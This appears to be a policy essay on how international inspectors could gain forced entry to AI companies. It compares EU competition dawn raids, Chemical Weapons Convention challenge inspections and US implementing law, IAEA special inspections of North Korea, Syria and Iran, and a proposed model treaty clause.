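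The Commission has searched homes much less often than offices. It first searched a home in May 2007, while investigating makers of marine hose, which carries oil to and from tankers. Inspectors visited producers in France, Italy and the United Kingdom while another team searched a director's home in the UK. The evidence from these searches, particularly the one at the home, enabled the Commission to fine the companies €131 million. It searched another home in 2008. A judge had to authorise each home search in advance, so these cases show that the Commission could obtain authorisation, but not how often directors refused entry.

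The evidence is better on what firms do after letting inspectors in. The Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for breaking a seal that inspectors had left overnight. It fined Suez Environnement and its subsidiary Lyonnaise des Eaux €8 million for the same offence. It raised a cartel fine on Sony by 30% after company representatives refused to answer questions and shredded documents. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Crackdown on IT obstruction of dawn raids* (2012) lists these cases alongside the first fine for obstructing a search of computer systems. Inspectors could not see incoming emails at the Czech company Energetický a průmyslový holding, which was fined €2.5 million, according to the National Law Review.

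Messaging apps have made this sort of obstruction easier. In June 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances, an American ingredients company, €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor after learning of the inspection. Police at the entrance would not have prevented the deletion.

If police rarely use force, that may be because the threat of it works. A firm that expects the police within an hour gains little by refusing entry, and it risks a fine. Koninklijke Wegenbouw Stevin's €27.36 million cartel fine included more than €2 million for refusing inspectors entry and for its lawyers' later attempt to keep them out of a director's office.

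It would also be consistent with firms preferring quieter obstruction, since a deleted message may go unnoticed, unlike a refusal at reception. Judging by the fines, some firms do seem to prefer this, but the fines cover only firms that got caught, so we can't tell how many others do the same. One could test the two explanations by comparing countries where force arrives quickly with countries where it takes days. If the threat of force keeps firms cooperative, refusals should be more common in the slower countries. Nobody can make that comparison without a count of refusals.

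### If the state does not send the police

If a member state refused to help, the Commission could start infringement proceedings against it under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, to which the state usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which explains the breach and sets a deadline for ending it. The Commission can take the case to the Court of Justice only if the state misses that deadline.

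In its first judgment in such a case, the Court would find that the state had broken EU law but would not fine it. Under Article 260, the Commission would have to return to the Court and show that the state had not complied with that judgment. The Court could then order a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both. The Commission can ask for a financial penalty in a first case if a state has failed to notify its national measures implementing a directive, but that exception would not cover a refusal to send police, because the duty to assist comes from a regulation.

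These proceedings are slow even when they never reach the Court. Infringement cases that the Commission closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and almost a fifth had lasted more than five years, according to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). About two thirds of procedures end after the first letter, and about 95% end before reaching the Court. A state that fights to a second judgment could therefore take far longer than the average.

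The Commission plans to allow fewer extensions and propose higher penalties. It also aims to issue some reasoned opinions within six months of the first letter, but that target is for states that are late in notifying national measures under a directive. Late transposition accounted for almost 70% of new cases in 2025. A refusal to send police would be a very different kind of case, and even six months would be too long.

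Suppose an AI company in a member state refused a lawful inspection and the state found reasons not to send the police. The company could delete its training logs the same day, while the state would normally have about two months to answer the Commission's first letter. By the time the Court ruled, inspectors might have nothing left to find. It would also be unclear what the state had to do to comply with the judgment, since it could promise to help next time and argue that it had done all it could. The Commission might therefore never have grounds to ask for a fine.

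The Court can act more quickly through interim measures, which are temporary orders issued before it decides a case. In 2017 the Commission sued Poland over logging in the Białowieża forest, and the Court's Vice-President ordered a halt a week later. But the Court can issue such an order only once a case is before it, and the Commission had sent Poland its first formal letter more than a year earlier. In an emergency the Commission can shorten the deadlines that come before a lawsuit, though hardly to a few hours. The Commission also complained that Poland had kept logging despite the order, and in November the Court threatened Poland with a penalty of at least €100,000 a day.

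The Commission appears never to have brought an infringement case against a state for refusing to help with a competition inspection that a firm opposed. Perhaps states have always helped, or have given way once the Commission complained, or perhaps no inspection has yet threatened a government's interests enough for it to refuse. The lack of cases is reassuring about ordinary cartels, but it gives little idea of how the system would cope if a government were protecting the firm.

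### State-owned railways and the Slovenian archives

The nearest competition cases involve railways, because governments often own the company that the Commission wants to inspect. On 29 March 2011, 32 Commission officials arrived at the Berlin, Frankfurt and Mainz offices of Deutsche Bahn, which the German federal government owns. They suspected that Deutsche Bahn's energy subsidiary charged other companies in the group less for electricity to run trains than it charged their competitors.

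Deutsche Bahn called its lawyers but did not oppose this inspection or the two that followed. The Commission therefore never asked Germany for assistance, according to the General Court's judgment in *Deutsche Bahn AG and Others v European Commission* (2013). When Deutsche Bahn later challenged the inspections, Spain, the Council and the authority that enforces European Economic Area rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein intervened in support of the Commission. Germany did not intervene.

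This shows that inspectors can search a state-owned firm's headquarters unannounced without the state getting in the way, but it does not show what Germany would have done if the company had locked the doors. German regulatory and competition authorities had already taken part in proceedings about the energy subsidiary's earlier prices, so parts of the state had reason to want the facts even though the state owned the company.

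In a similar Czech case, the Commission inspected České dráhy, the state-owned national railway, in April 2016. It suspected the company of setting fares below cost on the line between Prague and Ostrava to drive out private competitors. The Czech competition authority had opened its own case about those fares in 2012. After České dráhy challenged the inspection decision, the General Court in June 2018 annulled the parts that went beyond the Prague-Ostrava line and the suspected below-cost pricing. The case shows that a state-owned company can obtain protection in the EU courts like any other firm. But the dispute was about the scope of the decision and did not test whether Czech police would have forced entry.

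A Slovak case suggests that state-owned firms may also obstruct inspectors more quietly. In June 2016 the Commission inspected ZSSK, the state-owned passenger railway, in a cartel investigation. More than two years later, it formally accused the company of giving incorrect information and deleting data from a laptop during the inspection, according to CMS Law-Now's *European Commission charges Slovak rail company with dawn raid obstruction* (2018). This was an accusation, not a finding, and it does not implicate the Slovak government, since a company's staff can delete files without instructions from its owner.

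In all these cases the government's known interest was commercial: it stood to lose revenue or pay a fine through a company it owned, and it could survive either. A government conducting a secret military training run would have much more to lose by letting inspectors in. Its own regulators might also not know about the work, or might have orders to stay away.

Commission v Slovenia (C-316/19) is closer in one respect, because the state's police acted against an EU institution's interests. On 6 July 2016 police searched Slovenia's central bank and seized papers and computers. They were investigating whether officials, including the governor, had abused their powers during the rescue of a Slovenian bank in 2013. The material included documents from the European Central Bank (ECB), whose archives are inviolable under EU law. The police had a Slovenian court order and went ahead despite the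 governor's protest that the search violated this protection.

The Court of Justice ruled against Slovenia on 17 December 2020, more than four years after the search, but imposed no fine. The Court held that Slovenia had needed the ECB's consent or the Court's permission to seize the ECB's documents. Slovenia had also breached its duty of sincere cooperation by failing to work properly with the ECB afterwards to undo the unlawful effects of the seizure.

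The case shows that national courts and police can breach EU law, and that the EU may take years to establish that they did. But it was almost the reverse of a refused inspection, because the police seized documents that an EU institution wanted to protect, whereas a hostile host state would keep documents from inspectors. Slovenia was also pursuing a criminal investigation and does not seem to have been covering up its own conduct. The delay might have been worse for inspectors, because a company that keeps them out can destroy the evidence, while seized documents still exist.

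### What the reform would change

The European Commission (2025) concluded that Regulation 1/2003 had been largely effective but needed a legislative revision. According to its *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, the Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and discussed the options with interested parties in December. A draft is not expected until 2027. The most important ideas for refused inspections are preservation orders and better access to data stored elsewhere.

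A preservation order would require a firm to keep specified information, on paper or in digital form. If the Commission served one before the police arrived, deleting any of that information would be a separate breach. The order would also cover records kept outside the building. The Commission already has comparable powers under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

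The consultation drew 75 responses. Mondaq reports that some respondents thought preservation orders unnecessary because EU case law already obliges firms to preserve evidence, while others worried about computing costs and material held outside the EU. Supporters saw the orders as clearer and less intrusive than a dawn raid. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown warns that an order to preserve everything could disrupt a business with very large and complex systems. That objection would carry some weight at an AI company, where a single training run can generate enormous amounts of data. A narrower order, covering logs and the records of who changed them, might avoid much of the burden.

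A firm willing to defy an inspection decision could defy a preservation order too, and the Commission might be unable to prove what the firm had deleted. The orders would work better if the Commission could also address them to an independent cloud provider holding a copy of the data, because the provider would have less reason to risk a fine for its customer. This would help much less with an AI developer that ran its own data centre.

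Police help may not be enough to secure data stored elsewhere. Mayer Brown expects the Commission to claim a right to any data that someone can reach from the inspected premises. Once the police had forced the door, inspectors might then use a computer inside to reach records in several countries. But someone outside the building could still cut off the connection or change the passwords, and the police could then seize the computer and still be unable to reach the data.

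In a foreign-subsidies case, the Commission made an unannounced inspection of the EU premises of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded data. An EU court refused to suspend those demands. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission's Extensive "Dawn Raid" Powers* explains that the Commission can inspect a company's EU premises even if the company is incorporated elsewhere, and can require access to information on servers outside the EU. A company may in principle object that handing over the data would break foreign law. The order concerned temporary relief, so it did not settle every question about such conflicts. It also could not enable the Commission to search a server in China if both the company and the Chinese government refused.

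According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's planned remote inspections would only cover data it had already secured at the firm's premises or through a preservation order. Inspectors already sometimes copy data and continue examining it in Brussels, so they need less time inside the building. Under the plans, they would still have to get in first, or rely on the firm to preserve the data and hand it over.

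National differences could also shrink if EU law required a judge's approval before the most intrusive inspections, as most national systems do. Mayer Brown notes that Marc van der Woude, the President of the General Court, has publicly discussed this idea, although it is not among the Commission's three main proposals on inspection powers. Inspectors who arrived with a judge's approval would lose less time when a firm refused, but they would still need the state to send someone to enforce the approval.

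## First answer: bind national courts and police in advance

States could copy the EU model by treaty. Before any dispute arose, each state would pass a national implementing law to make the treaty's inspection duties binding on private firms. The law would let the state's courts issue warrants for international AI inspectors and require its police to execute them.

The best argument for binding courts and police in advance is timing. A government that signs early doesn't know whether the first refusal will come from one of its own companies or a rival country's, so it has some reason to want strong rules. By the time a company refuses, a judge has a statute to apply and a police commander has an order to carry out. A minister who wants to protect the company must then persuade them to break the law, which in many countries is much harder than ignoring an inspector's request for help. The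 law would also require companies to admit inspectors, which a treaty alone does not. Since only national officers would use force, governments would not have to accept foreign police on their soil.

States have already tried something close to this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons, whose ingredients often come from ordinary private factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to check compliance, and like the Commission's inspectors, they have no police of their own.

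### What the Convention requires at home

Article VII of the Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to adopt the measures needed to carry out its obligations. Each state must ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention bans states from doing, and back the ban with criminal law. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. The state must tell the OPCW what laws it has passed and assist the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which consists of its inspectors and other staff.

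Article VII leaves each state to work out how to get inspectors into a site that refuses entry, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". It does not mention warrants, judges or police, whereas Article 20(6) of Regulation 1/2003 explicitly mentions the police.

Some states have filled the gap with their own laws. Botswana's act, on Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* page, has sections on entry and search, and gives police officers the powers of inspectors in certain circumstances. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with very little chemical industry, passed an act in 2006 with a division on access by international inspectors, according to the legal database PacLII. So governments will pass such laws, at least where they expect the laws to impose little burden.

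Most of the Convention's inspections of private industry are routine. Article VI (OPCW text) requires states to declare the relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days of joining and then every year. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Sites that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents such as sarin, are checked most closely, through regular inspections and on-site monitoring instruments. Plants that handle chemicals on the other two lists face data checks and on-site inspections. The state must give inspectors access to all these sites.

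A routine inspection does not imply that anyone suspects the plant. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 plants at random, giving weight to geographical spread and to what it knows about each site. A judge therefore only has to check whether the plant is on the list and whether the OPCW followed its own selection rules. A treaty on AI could treat large data centres in the same way. Owners would declare them, and the inspecting body would choose some at random.

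### Inspections on demand

Random visits to declared sites will not find a secret factory, so the Convention also allows short-notice "challenge inspections". Article IX, set out on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* page, lets a state request one at "any facility or location" under another state's jurisdiction or control, whether declared or not. States should first try to settle their doubts by consultation where possible, but they may go straight to a request.

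The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. The Council can stop the inspection only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. It must decide within 12 hours, by three quarters of all its members (31 votes), so a divided or slow Council cannot block an inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both have seats, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members withhold their votes.

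Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex sets the timetable, and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a page on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives it in full. The timetable starts when the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host state which site the inspectors will visit |
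| Up to 12 hours after arrival | The host state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Up to 24 hours | The host state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a different one |
| Up to 36 hours | The host state brings the inspectors to the perimeter |
| Up to 108 hours | The host state gives access inside the requested perimeter |

Under the last limit, the two sides can argue at the site for up to 72 hours about the perimeter. If they cannot agree, the host state's version applies, but it must include everything inside the perimeter the requesting state drew. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host state agrees.

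Declared sites have a shorter timetable. The host state must bring inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours. At most of these sites, the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may then take no more than three hours.

A host state can therefore have five days to let inspectors into an undeclared site after learning which site they want to enter. That may be acceptable for a chemical plant, where contaminated pipes and soil are hard to clean and inspectors may take air, soil and wipe samples at the perimeter while they wait. It would be far too long for an AI company's digital records.

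The rules for watching the exits would not help either. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people on foot or personal passenger cars, so someone could carry a model out on a drive. More likely, staff would send it over the network. An AI treaty would need to extend exit monitoring to data cables, or at least impose an immediate duty to preserve records.

### How much the inspectors may see

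Once inside, inspectors work under what the Convention calls managed access, which means they negotiate with the host state over which rooms they enter and what they do there. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

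Managed access suits a chemical plant because the computers there are usually incidental to what inspectors want to know, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence. If an AI treaty copied this list unchanged, the host state could switch off the machines inspectors had come to examine. The treaty would need other ways to protect secrets, such as letting inspectors see how long a group of chips had been running without seeing the model itself.

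Paragraph 41 of Part X requires the host state to allow the greatest degree of access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property rights, searches and seizures. The state may also take measures to protect national security. But it may not use either ground to conceal a breach of the Convention's bans, and if it gives less than full access, it must try to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

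This is a sensible compromise for a state whose judges really control searches, but nobody at the site can rule on whether the state is using the clause honestly. Inspectors can only record what the state withheld. Their final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and the Director-General sends it to every state that has joined the Convention. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a violation.

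### A power nobody seems to have used

No state appears ever to have used this power. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American research and advocacy group, was still urging governments to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections". A July 2025 paper by the OPCW (2025) describes efforts to improve its readiness to conduct one, and there are no known reports of one since then.

Deterrence may be part of the explanation, because a government that could face inspectors at any building within days has a reason not to make weapons there. But it cannot explain why states that already believed another government was cheating did not ask for an inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, pointed out that in the Convention's early years the United States accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. The centre also raised the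 concern that an unused tool would lose its credibility.

Syria is the harder case. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma on 7 April 2018, killing about 43 people. Two years after the attack, the paper still called requesting such an inspection "uncharted territory".

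One reason may be that states preferred weaker inspections with Syria's consent to stronger, more confrontational ones without it. OPCW teams had been working in Syria since 2014, but under ground rules agreed with the Syrian foreign ministry, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank. In 2016 the OPCW noted that it could not complete its verification because the government was not cooperating fully.

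The rules also make requesting an inspection risky for a state. The state must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host state had five days to remove evidence, the accused government can claim that the inspection cleared it. The Council then considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost. The accuser may also expect a request in return to inspect one of its own sites.

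Governments do not have to explain why they never asked for an inspection, so nobody can settle how much each reason matters, but the cases of Iran and Syria suggest that the drawbacks of asking matter a good deal. Under the Convention, only governments can make the request. The Director-General told the Executive Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025). An AI inspecting body would be in a better position if its head could order an inspection, as the Commission can.

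### What an American judge must find

The United States, which hosts many of the companies that AI inspectors would want to visit, turned the Convention into domestic law in 1998, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. If OPCW inspectors want to see a private plant, the government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government may apply to a judge, who normally hears the application without the company present.

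For a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative search warrant, a kind that does not require suspicion of a crime. It submits a sworn statement showing, among other things, that:

- the Convention is in force for the United States;
- the plant has to report data and is open to routine inspection;
- the OPCW selected the plant according to the Convention's procedures;
- the inspection has a permitted purpose and keeps to the Convention's time limits;
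- the application lists the areas, items and documents that the inspectors will search.

For many plants, the statement must also show that the inspection stays within annual limits. A plant that handles Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals may receive only one routine inspection a year. For Schedule 3 and certain other chemical plants, the limit is 20 inspections a year nationwide. If the statement covers everything required, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. That leaves the judge little more discretion than a national judge has in an EU competition case.

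It is much harder to get an American judge to approve a challenge inspection. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, which roughly means good reason to believe a search will find evidence of a violation. The government must give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons, and any other evidence that someone has broken the act. In the EU, since Roquette Frères, a judge may ask for an explanation of the evidence but not for the evidence itself.

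So the inspection with the most urgent purpose must meet the strictest legal test. A foreign government whose suspicion rests on an intercepted phone call may not want to show it to an American court. Without that evidence, the judge may have to refuse the search. The United States could then argue that it had given the greatest degree of access its constitution allowed, and offer the inspectors something less than a search. The act also sets no deadline for the judge, although the Convention gives the state only 108 hours.

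Once the act authorises an inspection, wilfully refusing or delaying it is an offence. The original penalty was up to $25,000, with each day counting as a separate violation. *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, in the online text of the federal regulations (eCFR), now puts the maximum at $48,119. Someone who knowingly breaks the rule also risks a year in prison. The government can ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

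The fines would hardly trouble a large AI company, since a full year of refusal would cost it at most about $17.6 million. The Commission's daily penalty for a firm with a turnover of €20 billion can be more than 50 times the American daily maximum. The company's managers would probably worry more about prison and about officials arriving with a warrant.

The act also protects companies, which would matter to a firm afraid of losing its training methods. Government employees who wrongly disclose a company's confidential information face up to five years in prison, and the same provision covers the OPCW's staff (U.S. Code). Another section lets companies seek compensation from the United States for certain harm that OPCW inspectors cause (U.S. Code). Inspections may not extend to financial, pricing or research data unless the Convention requires it. An AI law could borrow the first two protections,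 but it could hardly keep the exclusion for research data, since the records of a training run might well count as research.

### The President's way out

The American scheme should work against a defiant company. The company can withhold consent, but it cannot overrule the warrant, and its managers risk prison if they obstruct it. The government, however, can block an inspection itself. Section 6727 of the same title lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. He does not have to show that it would, only to keep the denial consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. The section does not provide for a judge to review the denial.

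This is hard to reconcile with the Convention, because Part X allows a state to protect its secrets by managing what inspectors see, whereas section 6727 lets the President keep them out altogether. A denial could therefore be lawful under American law and still breach the treaty. The second answer covers what other states could do about such a breach.

The government can also quietly avoid helping inspectors by not applying for a warrant. Only the government can apply, and the act says that it "may" do so. A 1999 presidential order gave the task of obtaining and executing certain warrants to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss at will. The power to ask a court to compel compliance also belongs to the government. If the Commerce Department never applies for the warrant, the government has no denial to explain, and no judge will know that it failed to apply.

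Congress took a somewhat different approach in 2006, when it passed a law to carry out the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear sites and more information about them. The steps seem similar. The government seeks consent, and if the owner refuses, the government may seek an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly once the sworn statement is complete. The original maximum fine was also $25,000 a day.

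Under the nuclear law in the U.S. Code, the government can justify the choice of a site in two ways. It can show probable cause to believe that someone reported false or incomplete information and that the site contains evidence of it. Or it can show, without any suspicion, that the choice followed a reasonable general plan with specific, neutral criteria. For some visits that the IAEA may make at two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment, the constitution's limit on searches, permits.

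The national security exclusion is also different. As a state that already had nuclear weapons, the United States accepted the Additional Protocol voluntarily, and it wrote the exclusion into the agreement itself. The implementing law closes every current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance" to inspectors and forbids the government to declare such sites to the IAEA (U.S. Code). American officials must accompany inspectors everywhere else.

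For other countries, this exclusion is in one way better than the chemical veto, because they knew about it when the agreement was made and did not have to wonder whether a president would suddenly close a civilian plant to inspectors. But it also means that inspectors cannot visit the most sensitive sites. A similar exclusion for AI would open commercial data centres to inspection but leave out a secret military training run at a Defense Department laboratory, which might be the site a rival most feared.

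The two laws give a fair idea of what the United States would ask for in an AI treaty. Congress insisted on a presidential veto even for a class of weapons that the country had agreed to destroy, so it would probably insist on at least as much for a technology in which the government wants to lead.

### A model clause for AI

An AI treaty could still ask for more. A clause based on Article 20(6) to (8) of Regulation 1/2003, with changes for a host state that may itself be the suspect, might say the following in plain words:

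1. If inspectors find that someone is refusing an inspection under the treaty, the host state must give them the help they need to carry it out, including police.
2. The head of the inspecting body certifies the request. The certificate names the site and the inspectors, says which commitment they are checking and what they need to see, and explains why the body chose the site.
3. The body may take the certificate directly to a court that the state has named in advance. It may do this before the inspectors arrive, and the court must keep the application secret from the company and the government.
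4. The judge checks that the certificate is genuine, that the treaty covers the site, and that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the body for explanations, but may not demand its file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.
5. The judge rules within 24 hours. A judge who needs more information must say what is missing within that time, and must rule within 12 hours of receiving the answer.
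6. As soon as the company learns of the inspection, it must preserve its records, models and equipment. If it refuses entry, police guard the site until the judge has ruled.
7. A police service named in the national law carries out the order within six hours.
8. No minister, president or other official may cancel, suspend or delay the order. A government that wants to protect secrets may ask for limits on what inspectors see, and the judge decides if the two sides cannot agree. The limits must still leave the inspectors able to answer the question they came with.

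The exact number of hours is open to argument, but a deadline is essential. Article 20 works without one, but its drafters could assume that a member state wanted the inspection to happen. The Lille judge in the Roquette case ruled the same day, so 24 hours is plausible for a court that expects such requests.

Point 3 is the largest departure from existing practice. In the American laws the government applies for the warrant, and in the EU countries that require a court order the applicant is usually a national authority. If the inspecting body could apply directly, the Commerce Department could no longer block a warrant by failing to apply for one. But American warrants require a sworn statement, so someone from the body would have to swear to the facts and face punishment if they lied. International officials usually have immunity from national courts, which the body would have to waive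 for this purpose. A judge may also be uneasy about hearing only one side when that side is a foreign organisation.

Point 4 could conflict with the American constitution, because a judge who needs probable cause cannot accept a certificate alone, whoever signed it. The easiest solution is to rely as much as possible on inspections that do not require suspicion. If companies had to declare every data centre above a certain size, and the body chose which to inspect at random, an American judge could issue the kind of administrative warrant that already exists for chemical plants. Frequent random inspections would also spare governments from accusing each other. They would not cover undeclared data centres, for which the body would still need evidence it was willing to show a judge.

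Negotiations would be most likely to fail on point 8. If the United States refused to give up a veto, the next best option would be a list of excluded military sites, agreed in advance, with a limit on the number of chips at each. Other states could then decide before signing whether to accept these exclusions. A veto over any site at any time would be worse, because a government could use it to block inspection of whichever building turned out to matter.

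### Repeal, delay and classification

Binding courts and police in advance works only while the state is willing to keep its promise, because a state can undo its own law or avoid carrying it out. Its legislature can repeal the act or add a veto that the treaty does not allow. Its courts can claim to have lost the application, and its police can claim that no officers are available. The government can also classify the work at a site and forbid the company's staff from discussing it, even with a judge.

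Supporters of the scheme can reply that each of these moves is visible. Repeal normally takes a public vote, and the old law applies until the repeal passes. A 24-hour deadline makes delay easy to recognise, so a hostile government can no longer pass as merely indifferent. Even if a government resorts to classification, the inspectors can still report to every state in the treaty that they had a certificate for a site and were refused entry. The 1998 act also requires the President to report to Congress every year on inspections under the Convention, partly in unclassified form. A similar report on AI inspections could list every application and how long the court took.

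This reply is convincing for repeal and fairly convincing for delay. It is weaker for classification, because a government can have honest reasons to keep a site secret, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is hiding a violation or an ordinary defence project. It also assumes that the inspectors know where to look, since nobody has to refuse them entry to a data centre they have never heard of.

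How well this works also depends on how independent the judges and police are. In the United States, a judge can rule against the government, and officials who ignored a court order would face lawsuits and hostile questions in Congress. In China, the courts operate under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a law requiring judges to defy the government would add little to the government's own promise. The same clauses in a treaty between the two countries would therefore bind the United States much more than China, which would give American negotiators another reason to insist on a veto.

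## Second answer: treat refusal as a breach and make it costly

A treaty could also work without judges or police. Inspectors would name a site and a deadline. If they were not inside by then, the refusal itself would count as a breach by the host state, and other states would impose consequences agreed beforehand.

This approach is attractive because a refusal is much easier to prove than a violation. A secret training run may leave little that outsiders can see, but inspectors who have been turned away know where and when it happened and who refused them. The other states don't have to show what was in the building. The host state has to dispel the suspicion, which only it can easily do. If it has nothing to hide, it can let the inspectors in.

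The rule also means that inspectors would not have to work out whether the host state is hostile or merely slow, because the consequences are the same. A government that wants the inspection to happen but faces a defiant company would have good reason to send the police quickly, and to pass a law beforehand that lets it do so. The rule does not depend on independent courts, so it would apply to China as much as to the United States, where a president's national security veto would count as a refusal.

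### How a refusal becomes a finding

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has worked roughly like this for decades. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign safeguards agreements, which let the agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), on North Korea, reproduces the important clauses.

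Article 73 of North Korea's agreement lets the agency make a special inspection if the information it has from the state "is not adequate" for the agency to do its job. The agency can therefore seek one without evidence of a weapons programme. It must first consult the state, and it normally needs the state's agreement to see additional places. If they disagree, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent, and call on the state to act without delay, even if a formal dispute is under way.

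If the state still refuses, the Board can find that it has broken its agreement ("non-compliance"). The Board can also find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, which doesn't require proof that any is missing. It can report either finding to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency's own penalties are minor, such as withholding technical aid.

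Special inspections, like challenge inspections for chemical weapons, have rarely been used. The agency has formally invoked them only in Romania in 1992, where a new government invited the inspectors in, and in North Korea in 1993.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and inspections began in May. The government said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. By July the agency's laboratory results contradicted this. The plutonium and the waste should have come from the same fuel, but they matched neither each other nor the fuel's recorded history.

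The inspectors wanted to examine two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that they believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 North Korea allowed a short visit to one of them, where officials saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party.

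On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, formally requested access to both sites. On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and asked him to report again within a month. On 10 March North Korea put the inspectors off, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war". Two days later it announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The agency replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force until the withdrawal took effect, and on 16 March North Korea said it could not receive the inspectors. Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided his staff could still take samples. On 1 April, 51 days after his request, the Board made both findings and reported North Korea to the Security Council.

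The Council responded on 11 May by calling on North Korea to comply, according to an IAEA history of the dispute. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, WISE International reported. Over the following year, it let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. Then, in May 1994, it unloaded the fuel from the reactor in a way that prevented the agency from ever reconstructing the reactor's history. The Board cut off all technical aid except medical projects on 10 June, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

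North Korea ended up with a reward. In October 1994 the United States agreed to arrange for new reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts if North Korea froze and eventually dismantled its existing ones. The deal also kept inspectors at Yongbyon, where they monitored the freeze for eight years until North Korea cut the seals and expelled them in December 2002. The Board sent the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003). The Council didn't impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon and more than 13 years after Blix's request.

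North Korea was able to answer an inspection request by giving notice to leave. An AI treaty could at least avoid this weakness by treating notice given while a request is open as a refusal, with the usual consequences.

### Syria and Iran

In 2007 Israel bombed an undeclared site in eastern Syria. Syria denied any secret nuclear work, obstructed the IAEA's investigation from 2008 and cleared the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. It let one team visit, and the team's samples indicated that uranium had been there. The IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

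The answer came only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in late 2024 and the new government opened the country to inspectors. On 1 September 2026 the agency confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the agency, said only the fuel remained to be loaded, according to Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026). The agency also found 73 tonnes of uranium, most of it in fuel rods. Those who had taken Syria's obstruction as a sign of guilt were right, but confirming it took 18 years.

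Iran's case is still open. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament passed, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power plant, but not the bombed ones. The agency therefore cannot say what happened to 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

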